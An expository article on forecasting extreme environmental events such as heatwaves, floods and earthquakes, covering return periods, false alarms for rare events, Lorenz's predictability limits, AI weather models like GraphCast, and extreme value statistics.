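# Forecasting and early warning of extreme environmental events, and what it teaches about rare failures of technology

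## What an extreme event is and what it means to forecast one

An extreme event is a rare and usually harmful event in the far tail of what a system produces. Examples include record heatwaves, great floods, large earthquakes and the sudden failure of a hillside. Forecasters try to estimate how likely such an event is at a given place and time, early enough for people to act. Their field is fairly young and draws on meteorology, hydrology, seismology, statistics and the mathematics of systems that change over time. Ghil, Yiou and colleagues (2011) write in *Extreme events* that until two or three decades earlier, most science dealt with average behaviour and normal variability, and rare events were hard to study and even harder to predict.

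Researchers do not agree on one definition of an extreme event. Ghil and colleagues use a working definition with four conditions: the event is rare, it occurs irregularly, some measurable quantity takes an extreme value during it, and it arises within the system rather than from an outside shock. The last condition excludes asteroid strikes but allows heatwaves, which come from the same atmospheric motions as ordinary weather. Forecasters can therefore hope to learn something about extreme heatwaves from ordinary weather.

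Counting extreme events also requires a threshold. Farazmand and Sapsis (2018), in *Extreme Events*, set a level for a measurable quantity, such as the height of ocean waves, and call every excursion above it an extreme event. The level can be absolute (a day above 35°C) or relative (the hottest tenth of days). Seneviratne, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Weather and Climate Extreme Events in a Changing Climate*, a chapter of the sixth assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, allow both and require only that the event be rare for its place and time of year. Place matters a good deal. A cold wave in the winter of 2011/2012 killed hundreds of people in northern India, where shelter was short, at temperatures that would be normal in spring in northern Europe. The World Meteorological Organization gives that example in its *Guidelines on the Definition and Characterization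 of Extreme Weather and Climate Events* (2023). It leaves thresholds to national weather services and asks them to record each event's magnitude, duration and area.

Definitions of an extreme event differ on whether to include harm. In 2010 an earthquake of magnitude 7.1 struck Canterbury, New Zealand, and killed two people, while one of similar size and depth struck Port-au-Prince, Haiti, and caused more than 100,000 casualties. *Extreme events in biological, societal, and earth sciences* (2022), a review of 200 papers, uses the two earthquakes to show how two common definitions would classify the same ground motion differently. WMO leaves impact out of its definition and records it separately. That seems better for forecasting, because a forecaster can check a magnitude against an instrument, while deaths depend on buildings, wealth and the time of day. Harm becomes relevant when someone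 uses a forecast to decide whether to issue a warning, which is a separate message instructing people to act.

The tail of a probability distribution is the part that covers the rarest and largest values, and tails differ greatly in thickness. Under a bell curve, about one value in 740 is more than three standard deviations above the average, and about one in a billion is more than six above. The sizes of earthquakes and avalanches have much thicker tails that follow a power law, in which each doubling of size divides the frequency by the same factor. Very large events are then far more common than a bell curve would predict, as *Challenges in Complex Systems Science* (2012) notes.

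Engineers usually express rarity as a return period, the average time between events of at least a given size. A 100-year flood is a flood with a 1% chance of being equalled or exceeded in any one year. The name misleads many people. Over a 30-year mortgage, the chance of at least one such flood is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%. The US Geological Survey (USGS) reports in *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* that over 98 years, floods of the 10-year size on the Embarras River in Illinois came about a decade apart on average, but the gaps ranged from 4 to 28 years.

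Lead time is the time between a forecast or warning and the event. It can be days for a hurricane, but for an earthquake it is seconds to tens of seconds, because current warning systems detect a rupture that has already begun and send an alert before the shaking arrives.

Most of the systems behind these hazards are complex systems. The term has no precise technical definition, but Newman (2011), in *Complex Systems*, thinks most researchers would accept defining one as a system of many interacting parts whose joint behaviour is more than the sum of their individual behaviours. The atmosphere is such a system, since a hurricane arises from the interaction of many parcels of air, and so is a network of faults. Around 2010 researchers began to treat the hazards together on this basis. *Extreme Environmental Events* (2011), edited by Robert Meyers, collected 61 articles on earthquakes, tsunamis,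 volcanoes, climate and weather, and applied shared tools such as fractals, network theory and statistical physics. These tools are useful, but the hazards differ in ways that determine what can be forecast.

### Three forecasting questions

Whether an extreme event can be forecast is at least three questions: how often such events happen, whether one will happen in a particular place and period, and whether the system is becoming more prone to them. The heatwave in western North America in late June 2021 shows how widely the answers can differ. The temperature at Lytton, British Columbia, reached 49.6°C, a Canadian record, and the heatwave led to more than 1,000 deaths.

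In *Typicality of the 2021 Western North America Summer Heatwave*, Lucarini, Galfi and colleagues (2022) searched a 1,000-year computer simulation of the pre-industrial climate for weeks that departed from the seasonal normal by as much as the worst week of 2021. Near Portland, the simulation produced one about every 29 years. Near Vancouver, it produced one every 333 years, but this figure is rough because it is based on only three cases. At one point further inland, it produced none.

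Lucarini and colleagues report that few if any forecasting systems accurately estimated the heatwave's intensity a few weeks ahead. Someone can know that a heatwave of this size comes a few times in a millennium without knowing that one will come this June.

To address the third question, the same researchers raised the simulated temperatures by 1.2°C, as a rough stand-in for the warming since then. This modest change in the average had a very large effect on the tail, cutting the return period from 333 years to 53 near Vancouver and from 29 to 8 near Portland. The researchers acknowledge that leaving the variability around the average unchanged is a simplification.

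The worldwide frequency of large earthquakes is well known. An average year has about 17 of magnitude 7 or more, according to the Pacific Northwest Seismic Network's page *Earthquake Prediction*. In *What is the difference between earthquake early warning, earthquake forecasts, earthquake probabilities*, USGS uses the word "prediction" only for a statement that gives the date and time, location and magnitude of an earthquake. Nobody has ever made a successful prediction of a major earthquake. Seismologists instead give probabilities, such as a 60% chance of a magnitude 6.7 earthquake in the Los Angeles area within 30 years.

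That figure is mostly an answer to the first question, although it is given for a particular place and period, as an answer to the second would be. Seismologists typically estimate a long-run average rate from past earthquakes or from how fast a fault slips, assume the rate stays constant, and calculate the chance of an earthquake in a chosen period. The result is a base rate, meaning how often an event happens when nothing special is known about the present case. A forecast in the stronger sense uses information about the present to adjust the base rate. Aftershock forecasts do this, because the chance of further earthquakes rises after a large one and then declines in a fairly regular way.

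### Four ways extremes arise

A forecaster's choice of method depends on how the event comes about. Farazmand and Sapsis argue that even partial knowledge of the mechanism can show which quantities to watch, though they caution that knowing it does not guarantee a forecast.

Some extreme events are unusually large versions of ordinary fluctuations. In June 2021 soils in the south of the region were already dry, and on June 25 a stationary ridge of high pressure, which meteorologists call a block, formed over the west. Both conditions are familiar, but here they combined, and the ridge was exceptionally strong. Lucarini and colleagues describe such cases with large deviation theory, the mathematics of how fast probabilities shrink in the tail of a distribution. Let F be the excess heat that builds up at one place over a week or two. The probability that F exceeds a high level z is roughly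 exp(−I), where I measures the improbability of the most likely starting state of the atmosphere that leads to that much heat. Because the exponential falls so steeply, most heatwaves that extreme at one place should develop from states close to that one, and so should resemble one another. In the simulation, the 20 strongest heatwaves at each inland location did tend to share a similar large-scale weather pattern. For events of this kind, tail statistics are useful for estimating frequency, and weather models for forecasting the particular case.

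**A cascade from a small trigger.** An earthquake starts when a small patch of a fault slips and loads the neighbouring patches, which may then slip too. *Earthquakes cannot be predicted* (Geller, Jackson and colleagues, 1997) argued that any small earthquake has some chance of growing into a large one, and that the outcome depends on details of the Earth's interior too fine to measure. If so, the start of a great earthquake looks like the start of a trivial one. *A probabilistic view on rupture predictability* (2022) compares this cascade model with the rival preslip model, in which a fault first slides quietly until the moving zone reaches a critical size. The size of that zone might reveal the final magnitude at the outset, whereas in the cascade model small and large ruptures can be told apart only after about half the rupture has passed. Choosing between the two models may be too simple.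 *Earthquakes big and small* (2024) treats real ruptures as a mixture of processes that nobody yet fully understands, and suggests that large earthquakes may on average start from larger patches. While the question remains open, forecasters of cascades work mainly with rates and probabilities over an area.

Some slopes creep for weeks or months before they collapse. As the ground moves, cracks join up and the surface holding the slope weakens, so the remaining intact material carries more load and the creep speeds up. A geologist can measure the speed with radar or a row of survey markers and use it to estimate a probable date of collapse. This works only if the slope creeps first and instruments are monitoring it. An earthquake or a cloudburst can bring down a hillside with almost no creep beforehand.

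**Crossing a tipping point.** A tipping point is a threshold at which a small change in conditions moves a system abruptly to a different state. The usual example is the Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries warm, salty water north, where it cools, sinks and returns at depth. The circulation partly sustains itself because the salt it carries helps the northern water sink. Rain and meltwater dilute that salt. In simple models, enough fresh water weakens the sinking, and the weaker flow then brings less salt. Beyond a threshold in these models, the circulation declines to a weak state, where it can stay even if the fresh water later returns to its old level.

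*Tipping points in open systems* (2011) distinguishes three ways a system can cross a tipping point. Conditions may drift until the current state loses its stability, random disturbances may push the system out of a state that is still stable, or conditions may change faster than the system can follow. Only gradual loss of stability gives a forecaster much to measure, chiefly a slower recovery from small disturbances. *Statistical physics approaches to the complex Earth system* (2020) gives the abrupt warmings of the last ice age as an example of transitions caused by random disturbance, and reports that such transitions show none of the usual early-warning signals. But *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) explains that random disturbances are more likely to tip a system that is already close to losing stability. Measuring stability may therefore help a forecaster estimate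 how likely a transition is, even when its date cannot be predicted.

### Why most alarms for rare events are false

Suppose an event happens on 1 day in 1,000, and a detector catches 90% of the events but gives a false alarm on 5% of the other days. Only about 2% of its alarms would be correct, although most people would call this a good detector and expect an alarm to mean that the event is probably coming.

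Take 100,000 days, or about 274 years. The event happens on 100 of them, and the detector catches 90. On the remaining 99,900 days it sounds falsely 4,995 times. That makes 5,085 alarms, of which 90 are real:

90 / (90 + 4,995) ≈ 1.8%

An alarm still raises the chance of the event from 0.1% to 1.8%, nearly eighteenfold, and on a day without an alarm, the chance is only about 1 in 9,500. But people living with the detector would hear an alarm about every three weeks and see the event about once every three years.

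Catching more events hardly makes the alarms more reliable. If a detector missed nothing but had the same 5% false alarm rate, only 2% of its alarms would be right. For half its alarms to be right, the original detector would have to cut its false alarms from 5% of ordinary days to about 0.09%. The event is so rare that even a small error rate on ordinary days produces far more false alarms than real ones. If the event happened on 1 day in 10, two-thirds of the original detector's alarms would be right.

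Seismologists face this problem with earthquake precursors. Proposed precursors include swarms of small earthquakes, radon in well water and strange animal behaviour, but USGS notes that most of these often occur with no earthquake afterwards. One forecast in China several decades ago, based on small earthquakes and restless animals, saved lives because many people slept outdoors before the main shock. The next large earthquake in China came without precursors and killed thousands. Even a small earthquake, which is a precursor with a sound physical basis, is rarely followed by a larger one. Worldwide, about 5% of earthquakes are followed within a week by a larger one nearby. That is far above the chance in an ordinary week, but evacuating after every earthquake would still be unnecessary about 19 times in 20.

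### Three sources of difficulty

Better detectors are hard to build for reasons that recur across all these hazards. One is that nobody can measure the present state of the atmosphere completely, and in a chaotic system small gaps in that knowledge grow into large errors in the forecast. Farazmand and Sapsis note that the resulting uncertainty is especially large during extreme episodes.

Extreme events are also hard to forecast because the observations that forecasters use to tune their models contain few of them. For the Big Piney River in Missouri, USGS estimates with 90% confidence that the flow in a 100-year flood is between 36,600 and 56,400 cubic feet per second. The upper figure is about one and a half times the lower. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, lets statisticians estimate events larger than any on record, but the estimates still rest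 on limited data.

The system may also change, so the record describes conditions that no longer hold. New pavement sends rain into rivers faster, dams hold it back, and a warmer atmosphere carries more water. Seneviratne and colleagues point out that warming can make an event fairly probable today even if the observational record contains nothing like it. Such an event surprises people when it happens.

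## Finding out how far ahead an event can be forecast

Every weather forecast starts with a small error that grows as the forecast runs. The predictability horizon is the lead time at which the forecast becomes no better than the base rate. Beyond it, a forecaster can still say how often storms strike in October, but not whether one will strike on the 20th.

Meteorologists have long thought that day-to-day weather can be forecast at most about two weeks ahead. Much of the theory behind that limit comes from Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who made two different arguments about how forecast errors grow. Simulations have mostly supported him. Since 2024, experiments with AI weather models, which are neural networks trained on past weather to predict the next state of the atmosphere, have reopened the question.

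### How a small error grows

In *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, Lorenz (1963) studied three equations that give a very simplified description of a layer of fluid heated from below. The equations contain no randomness, so the same starting state always leads to the same future. Yet almost none of the solutions settled into a repeating cycle, and two solutions that began almost alike drifted apart until they had little in common. This behaviour is now called chaos.

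To see how fast the solutions separate, Lorenz looked at one variable that rises to a series of peaks. The height of each peak almost exactly determines the height of the next. He replaced this relation with a simple rule for numbers between 0 and 1. The rule doubles the number and, if the original number was above one half, subtracts the result from 2. Starting from 0.3, the rule gives 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4. Starting from 0.301, it gives 0.602, 0.796 and 0.408. The gap between the two sequences doubles at every step, growing from 0.001 to 0.008 in three steps.

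If errors keep doubling like this, the horizon depends on how many doublings it takes for the initial error to reach the largest error that a user can tolerate:

horizon = doubling time × log₂(tolerated error / initial error)

Suppose errors double every 2 days and the initial error is 1/64 of the tolerated one. The error doubles six times before it reaches the tolerated level, so the forecast horizon is 6 × 2 = 12 days. Observations twice as accurate would add one doubling, or 2 days. Extending the horizon from 12 to 24 days would require an initial error 64 times smaller.

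The tolerated error depends on the user. Someone who only wants to beat the base rate can accept an error almost as large as the difference between two randomly chosen days in the same season. The same forecast has a shorter horizon for a user who needs to know which valley will flood, because that user can accept far less error. The formula also assumes a constant doubling time, but real errors grow more slowly as they approach their maximum.

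Lorenz wrote that the atmosphere's forecast horizon could conceivably be a few days or a few centuries, and he did not estimate it. He proposed running a model twice from nearly identical states and timing how long the two runs stay close, a method researchers still use. In 1966 Jule Charney and colleagues reported that errors doubled in five days in an early global model. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) says the two-week figure was extrapolated from that result. Later estimates of the doubling time are mostly shorter. In a 1972 talk, Lorenz used about three days for errors in the position and strength of storm systems, and recent models give about one day for errors of the size found in current forecasts. These estimates are not strictly comparable because they use different measures of error.

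### Why better measurements may stop helping

Under the 1963 argument, forecasts could in principle extend any number of days ahead, because each halving of the initial error adds the same number of days, however small the error already is. In 1969 Lorenz argued that the atmosphere is harder to forecast than that, because it contains motions of many sizes and errors in the small ones grow faster. A storm system a thousand kilometres across contains clouds, which contain eddies. An error in one eddy soon spoils the forecast of its cloud, and errors in the clouds eventually spoil the forecast of the storm.

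Suppose a forecaster who can observe only large patterns can forecast 8 days ahead. New instruments then reveal motions half as large. If errors grow twice as fast each time the scale halves, these instruments add only 4 days. The next halving adds 2 days and the one after that adds 1. The total, 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 and so on, never passes 16 days, however fine the measurements become. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, does the same sum for a weather model that forecasts storm systems well for 7 days, and gets a limit of 14 days.

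Palmer calls this limit the "real butterfly effect" because people often use "butterfly effect" for the milder kind of chaos in the 1963 equations. In Lorenz's 1969 model, the forecast horizon grew with the size of the motion, from about an hour for individual cumulus clouds to a few days for storm systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns. A forecaster should therefore expect much less notice of a cloudburst over one town than of a heatwave over half a continent.

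The total stays finite only because the gains shrink quickly. If errors grew at the same rate at every scale, each improvement in the example would add another 8 days. Lorenz's result therefore requires small motions to hold enough of the atmosphere's energy. Rotunno and Snyder (2008), in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, report that Lorenz's theory is widely accepted but his model less so. The main objection is that he combined equations for two-dimensional flow with the "5/3" spectrum, an energy distribution in which small motions have a relatively large share of the energy. Palmer adds that, as of 2024, nobody knew whether the equations of fluid motion strictly have the property Lorenz proposed.

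Physics-based models, which solve equations for how the air moves, behave much as he expected. Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, ran the German model ICON from five starting states that differed by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty. In the most detailed version, the variance of the wind between runs grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours. The differences grew first where it was raining, because small disturbances change which thunderstorms form. They then spread outward and affected larger and larger weather patterns.

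To look for a limit, Selz and Craig repeated the experiment with ten sizes of initial error. The horizon lengthened steadily as they reduced the error to a tenth of its present size, in line with the 1963 formula. Below that, each reduction added less, and the horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days. They counted a forecast as useless once the spread between runs reached a quarter of its maximum, so a more tolerant user would get a longer horizon. The most detailed version of ICON needed too much computing for these long runs, so they used versions with grid spacings of 20 km or more.

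Other physics-based estimates are somewhat longer. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues found that reducing initial errors tenfold would extend skill in the middle latitudes from the current limit of roughly 10 days to about 15. In simulations by Falko Judt and others that represented thunderstorms directly, errors stopped growing after 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics. An ensemble (many runs from slightly different starting states) can have some skill up to about 23 days because averaging removes part of the random error.

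The butterfly effect is probably not the main limit on current forecasts. Durran and Gingrich (2014) examined ensemble simulations of two winter storms, in which the initial errors were largest at the longest wavelengths. They suggest that errors in the large patterns, and not only those spreading up from the smallest scales, may often limit regional forecasts. This fits the results from the ICON model, where the butterfly effect became important only when initial errors fell below about a tenth of their present size.

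### Skill at 33 days, with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim took weather that had already happened and searched for starting states from which a model would have forecast it well. They used GraphCast, Google DeepMind's AI weather model, in a version that divides the globe into cells one degree of latitude and longitude across. Their record of past weather was ERA5, a reconstruction that combines observations with a physics-based model.

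The researchers began each search with the ERA5 state for a given date and made a two-day forecast. They compared it with the weather that followed, calculated how each number in the starting state had affected the error, changed those numbers slightly and ran the forecast again. After up to 100 rounds, they lengthened the forecast by three days and repeated the process, until the forecast covered 14 days. They did this for 732 starting times, two a day throughout 2020, a year outside GraphCast's training data. For every sixth day, 61 cases, they extended the forecast to 32 days, using higher numerical precision.

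The adjusted starting states reduced the average squared error at ten days by 86%. All 732 forecasts improved, by 77% to 91%. In the longer runs, forecasts of the air flow about 5 km up remained useful for 27.5 days. Forecasts are commonly considered useful while the correlation between forecast and actual departures from normal is at least 0.6. There was still some detectable skill at 33 days.

These are hindcasts, forecasts made for past dates, and the researchers used the outcome to make them, which a forecaster on the starting date could not have done. The results show that such starting states exist for GraphCast, but Vonich and Hakim acknowledge that nobody has shown how to find one before the weather happens. They also tried adding the average of all their corrections to each original state, which requires no knowledge of the particular month, but this reduced the error by only 1–2%.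 Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from corrections specific to each date.

The search still did more than encode the later weather in the starting state, because a starting state has roughly ten million adjustable numbers and the 32 days of weather it had to reproduce contain 64 times as many. The corrections were also about as large as the usual errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state, so the adjusted states are plausible. On average, the corrections strengthened the overturning circulation of the tropics, which other evidence suggests is too weak in ERA5. A check on 12 cases with a different reconstruction of past weather gave similar improvements.

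However, the adjusted states may correct for GraphCast's faults as well as errors in ERA5. To find out, Vonich and Hakim put all 732 states into Pangu-Weather, a Huawei AI weather model with a different design. Pangu-Weather should benefit from more accurate starting states but not from corrections for GraphCast's faults. Its improvement peaked at 21% on day four, when GraphCast's was 62%, and some of its forecasts got worse.

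Pangu-Weather was at some disadvantage in this test because it accepts only one of the two moments that make up a GraphCast starting state and does not use vertical air speed. But in *Predictability Limit of the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave from Deep-Learning Sensitivity Analysis*, Vonich and Hakim (2024) had earlier found similar improvements in both models for a single event and concluded that model error mattered little. With 732 cases, they now think it matters a good deal.

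### What AI weather models leave out

GraphCast and similar models may also be unreliable for measuring how far ahead weather can be forecast. Selz and Craig gave six AI weather models the same tiny differences in starting state that they had given ICON. In Pangu-Weather and Microsoft's Aurora, errors did not grow rapidly at first, and the forecast range had no limit, since each reduction in the initial error kept adding the same number of days. Other models did show a limit, about 15 days for GraphCast, but it came from rounding errors in the computer chips, which added noise across the globe regardless of where rain was falling. When the researchers moved two of the models to a different type of processor, the rapid error growth disappeared.

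In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found a stranger symptom of the same problem. They trained one network on ERA5 to forecast the next day's weather and an identical one to work out the previous day's. The forecasts had skill up to 9.1 days ahead, and the "backcasts" up to 6.5 days into the past.

Backcasting, or calculating past weather from present weather, should be practically impossible because friction and mixing destroy information. Once milk has mixed into coffee, nobody can tell where it was poured. When a physics-based calculation runs backwards, small errors grow very rapidly, especially at the smallest scales. A neural network that can run the weather backwards for almost a week must have learned a smoother system than the real atmosphere.

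Hassanzadeh and colleagues blame the training data, which leave out small, fast motions. A network trained on such data can learn how thunderstorms affect the larger flow on average, without simulating individual storms or the errors that grow inside them. The researchers tested this on a simple set of equations by Lorenz, with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, by training 12 networks of the same design on different selections of data. Networks trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast well, could run backwards and showed no butterfly effect. Training on all the variables at the finest time step gave forecast errors about seven times as large. Backward runs blew up, and tiny errors grew rapidly, much as they do in the equations.

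The researchers ran a similar test on real weather with Pangu-Weather, which has four separate networks that step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. With shorter steps, small errors grew faster and more like those in ICON, and the period of useful skill fell from 9.3 days to 2.0. But skill may also have fallen because every step adds some error of its own, and a nine-day forecast takes 9 steps with the 24-hour network and 216 with the 1-hour network. The 1-hour network also produced fine detail that ERA5 barely contains, which the researchers treat as a warning sign. Their evidence from the simple equations is stronger, because they could add the fast variables to those equations without changing the step length.

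Newer AI models produce ensembles and represent uncertainty directly. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, September 2026) compared four of them with the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Each model made 50 runs from the same date in June 2021. The spread between runs grew realistically in patterns thousands of kilometres across.

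At about 400 km, the comparison is not very informative for three of the models, because their runs already differed as much as they could at that scale when the forecasts began. Only NeuralGCM, which combines physics equations with a neural network, started with a small enough spread for rapid growth to be possible, and the expected growth did not appear. Its coarse grid may be partly responsible. With one start date and one informative model, the comparison gives modest support to the conclusion that Selz and Craig reached with more direct tests.

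### What each side infers about the two-week limit

Vonich and Hakim argue that if small-scale errors ended all forecast skill after about two weeks, no starting state should give a good forecast beyond that. For every date they tried, they found starting states that did, and they conclude that the atmosphere's large patterns are probably predictable for at least 30 days. They suggest that small errors may have only a weak effect on these patterns, and that the lack of a butterfly effect in AI models is not necessarily a fault.

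Selz and Craig draw the opposite conclusion. They consider physics-based models more reliable for this question. The AI models give conflicting results about whether a limit exists, and some give a different result when run on a different processor. ICON, a physics-based model, reproduces the whole chain from thunderstorms to continental weather at several resolutions.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues' explanation implies that the slow growth of errors in an AI model is a property of the simplified system the network has learned, so it would be poor evidence of how far ahead the real atmosphere can be forecast. But they also warn against treating a physics-based model as the truth, since most of what researchers know about the butterfly effect comes from simulations with known shortcomings. Researchers can't check the models by running the real atmosphere twice from nearly the same state. Lorenz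 suggested in 1963 that two past days with nearly identical weather could serve as a natural experiment, but he later estimated that a close enough match would take impractically long to occur.

 

The 33-day result does not settle how far ahead weather can be forecast. In a chaotic model, a slight change at the start can alter the weather weeks later, so a search with hindsight might find a starting state whose growing errors happen to imitate the effect of disturbances that GraphCast does not represent. The hindcast would then succeed even if those disturbances had made the real weather unforeseeable. The improvement in Pangu-Weather was small, as one would expect if part of the gain arose in this way. A better test would be to run the adjusted states in a detailed physics-based model, which Vonich and Hakim suggest as future work. If most of the improvement remained, the two-week limit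 would be hard to defend.

Physics World's *How far ahead can we predict the weather?* describes a much higher limit proposed by Wei Zhang and Zoltan Toth. They argue that incoming sunlight carries unavoidable randomness, so all information about the starting state is gone once sunlight has replaced all the energy in the atmosphere. They calculate from measured energy flows that this takes about 129 days. This is an upper bound and does not show that anyone could forecast a particular day's weather four months ahead.

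The dispute matters less to forecasters today than it appears from the numbers. Even under the physics-based estimates, a tenfold cut in initial errors could extend skilful forecasts by several days. The two sides expect different returns from better measurements only beyond that point.

### Larger events and more predictable states

Whether the worst events give the clearest warning depends on how they arise. Suppose a quantity follows a bell curve and has a correlation of 0.8 from one day to the next, and an alarm sounds on the 5% of days when it is highest. The alarm comes the day before about 65% of the values more than two standard deviations above average, and before about 94% of those more than three above. The larger events are easier to catch because they usually follow a day that was already unusually high.

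However, the alarms are less reliable for larger events because those events are rarer. About 29% of alarms precede a value above two standard deviations, but only about 2.5% precede one above three.

The advantage can disappear when the system is driven by sudden shocks whose sizes have a thick-tailed distribution. Each of the largest jumps then usually comes from a single exceptional shock, and the day before it looks ordinary. The cascade model of earthquakes is an extreme case, since in it a great earthquake begins in the same way as a small one. The area an event covers also affects how far ahead it can be forecast. A heatwave is part of a large, slowly changing weather pattern, and forecasters predicted the 2021 heatwave in North America at least seven days ahead, although they underestimated its strength.

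The horizon also changes from day to day. Palmer illustrates this with Lorenz's 1963 equations, whose solutions circle one of two centres and occasionally switch to the other. From some starting points, a small cluster of states stays together for a whole circuit. But if the cluster starts almost midway between the centres, it soon splits, and nobody can tell which side the system will end up on. Ziehmann-Schlumbohm, Fraedrich and Smith used the same equations in *Ein internes Vorhersagbarkeitsexperiment im Lorenz-Modell* (1995) to show that an average doubling time need not be typical of the system.

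Heavy thunderstorms over North America can sharply reduce the skill of forecasts downstream, as can a tropical cyclone that moves into the middle latitudes and changes into an ordinary storm system. Forecasters estimate how far ahead they can predict from current conditions by running an ensemble, typically of about 50 forecasts. The present state is fairly predictable if the runs stay close together for ten days, but if they scatter after four, a forecast for day ten deserves little confidence, even though it is well within the two-week limit.

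## Estimating how often an event happens

Forecasters usually estimate the base rate of an extreme event from past records, and the method depends on how many such events the records contain. If there are dozens, forecasters can divide the number of events by the number of years. If there are none, the record still sets an upper limit on the rate. If the record holds a few large values, they can use extreme value theory to estimate how often events larger than any on record happen. When the record is too short even for that, researchers simulate the events it lacks.

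### When the event has never happened

Suppose an event has the same probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance that it never happens is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the largest probability that is reasonably compatible with seeing no events in n trials. For large n, this is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend this rule to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has performed 300 operations without a particular complication can be 95% confident only that the risk is below 1%. Similarly, if a river has not topped a levee in 100 years, the annual chance could still be as high as 3%, or once in 33 years. Showing that the annual chance is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 years without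 a flood.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that adding up several such limits exaggerates the total risk. If each of a machine's ten parts has passed 300 tests without failing, the limit for each part is 1%, and the ten limits add up to 10%. But if every part were as bad as its limit allows, it would be extremely unlikely for none to fail in 3,000 tests. Applying the rule to all the tests together gives a limit of about 1% for the whole machine.

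### Fitting a curve to the largest values

If the record contains some large values, a statistician can fit a curve to them and extend it. The choice of curve has a mathematical justification similar to that of the bell curve. Sums of many independent values tend towards a bell curve for most original distributions. Under fairly mild conditions, the largest of many independent values tends towards another family of curves, the generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution. For the highest value in a year, it has the form

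Pr(maximum ≤ z) = exp{−[1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}

The location μ marks where typical yearly maxima lie, and the scale σ measures how much they vary. The shape ξ controls the upper tail. If ξ is negative, the distribution has a highest possible value, μ − σ/ξ. If ξ is zero, the tail has no upper limit but thins out exponentially. If ξ is positive, the tail follows a power law and very large values are much more common.

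Yearly maxima waste data, since the second-worst storm of one year may be worse than the worst storm of the next. The alternative is to use every value above a high threshold u. Above such a threshold, the values approximately follow the generalized Pareto distribution:

Pr(Y > y, given Y > u) = [1 + ξ(y − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ)

The shape ξ means the same as before, while σ now measures how far values typically exceed the threshold. Researchers have also begun to use this mathematics to estimate rare failures of language models.

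Clarkson, Eastoe and Leeson (2022), in *The importance of context in extreme value analysis*, explain that a low threshold lets in ordinary values to which the theory does not apply, while a high one leaves too few values to fit. If the distribution describes the values above one threshold, it also describes those above every higher threshold, with the same shape. A statistician can therefore fit the curve at a series of thresholds and pick the lowest one above which the estimated shape stays roughly constant. Hot or wet days tend to come in runs, so statisticians commonly keep only the highest value in each run.

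Sometimes no threshold works. Clarkson and colleagues tried to fit the generalized Pareto distribution to surface temperatures on the Greenland ice sheet, where readings cluster just below 0°C because warmer ice melts. It fitted so badly that they instead described the whole range of temperatures with a mixture of bell curves.

### Why the shape matters so much

Imagine a rain gauge with a threshold of 100 mm in a day, two exceedances a year on average, and a scale of 20 mm. If λ is the number of exceedances a year, the level that the rain exceeds once in T years on average is

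level = u + (σ/ξ) × [(λT)^ξ − 1]

For the 100-year level, λT is 200. With a shape of 0.1, 200^0.1 is about 1.70, so the level is 100 + 200 × 0.70, or 240 mm. The table gives the same calculation for two other shapes and other return periods.

| Shape ξ | Median storm above threshold | 10-year level | 100-year level | 1,000-year level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 113 mm | 152 mm | 182 mm | 206 mm |
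| 0.1 | 114 mm | 170 mm | 240 mm | 328 mm |
| 0.3 | 115 mm | 197 mm | 360 mm | 685 mm |

The typical storm is almost the same in all three cases, but an engineer building for the 100-year storm would need to plan for twice as much rain under the last shape as under the first. Under the first shape, no storm could exceed 300 mm of rain.

These shapes are hard to distinguish using a short record. With n exceedances, the standard error of the estimated shape is about (1 + ξ)/√n. Fifty years of data give 100 exceedances, so if the true shape is 0.1, the standard error is 0.11. A typical 95% interval would run from −0.12 to 0.32, which includes all three shapes. Halving the error would take 200 years of data.

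Liu et al. (2025), in *Capturing Unseen Spatial Heat Extremes Through Dependence-Aware Generative Modeling*, saw this instability in a climate simulation, where they could compare a fit with several centuries of further data. When they fitted a GEV distribution to 36 simulated years, the estimates for long return periods depended heavily on which years were in the sample. Zeder, Sippel and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of a short observational record*, used large sets of climate simulations and artificial data to show that short records also generally lead to underestimates of extreme temperatures, which makes heatwaves seem rarer than they are.

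### The heatwave above the supposed maximum

All these fits assume that the distribution stays the same over time. To allow for warming, statisticians make the parameters depend on the global mean temperature, T. Often they let only the location parameter μ change, so that μ = μ₀ + αT, where α is the local rise in extremes per degree of global warming. The whole distribution then shifts upward as the climate warms, including its upper limit if it has one. A return period therefore refers to the climate of a particular year, because the same temperature becomes more common with further warming.

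*Statistics of Temperature Extremes and Implications for Electrical Power Infrastructure* (2026) fits yearly maximum temperatures in France with a distribution that changes over time. From 1850 to about 2000 the distribution hardly moved, and half of the yearly maxima were above about 33°C. As the climate warms, the distribution's upper bound rises to include temperatures that were once above it. The paper treats this moving bound as a hard limit on the heat that power equipment could face, but the 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest is a strong reason not to.

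In *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast*, Philip, Kew and colleagues (2022) averaged daily maximum temperatures over an area that includes Portland, Seattle and Vancouver. The record for this average was 34.0°C before 2021, and it reached 39.7°C in June 2021. The researchers fitted a GEV distribution to the data up to 2020, with a location parameter that shifted with global temperature. The distribution fitted those years very well. Its shape parameter was about −0.4, which implied an upper limit of 35.5°C, with an uncertainty of 1.3°C. The heatwave exceeded this limit by more than 4°C, so its probability under the fitted distribution was zero.

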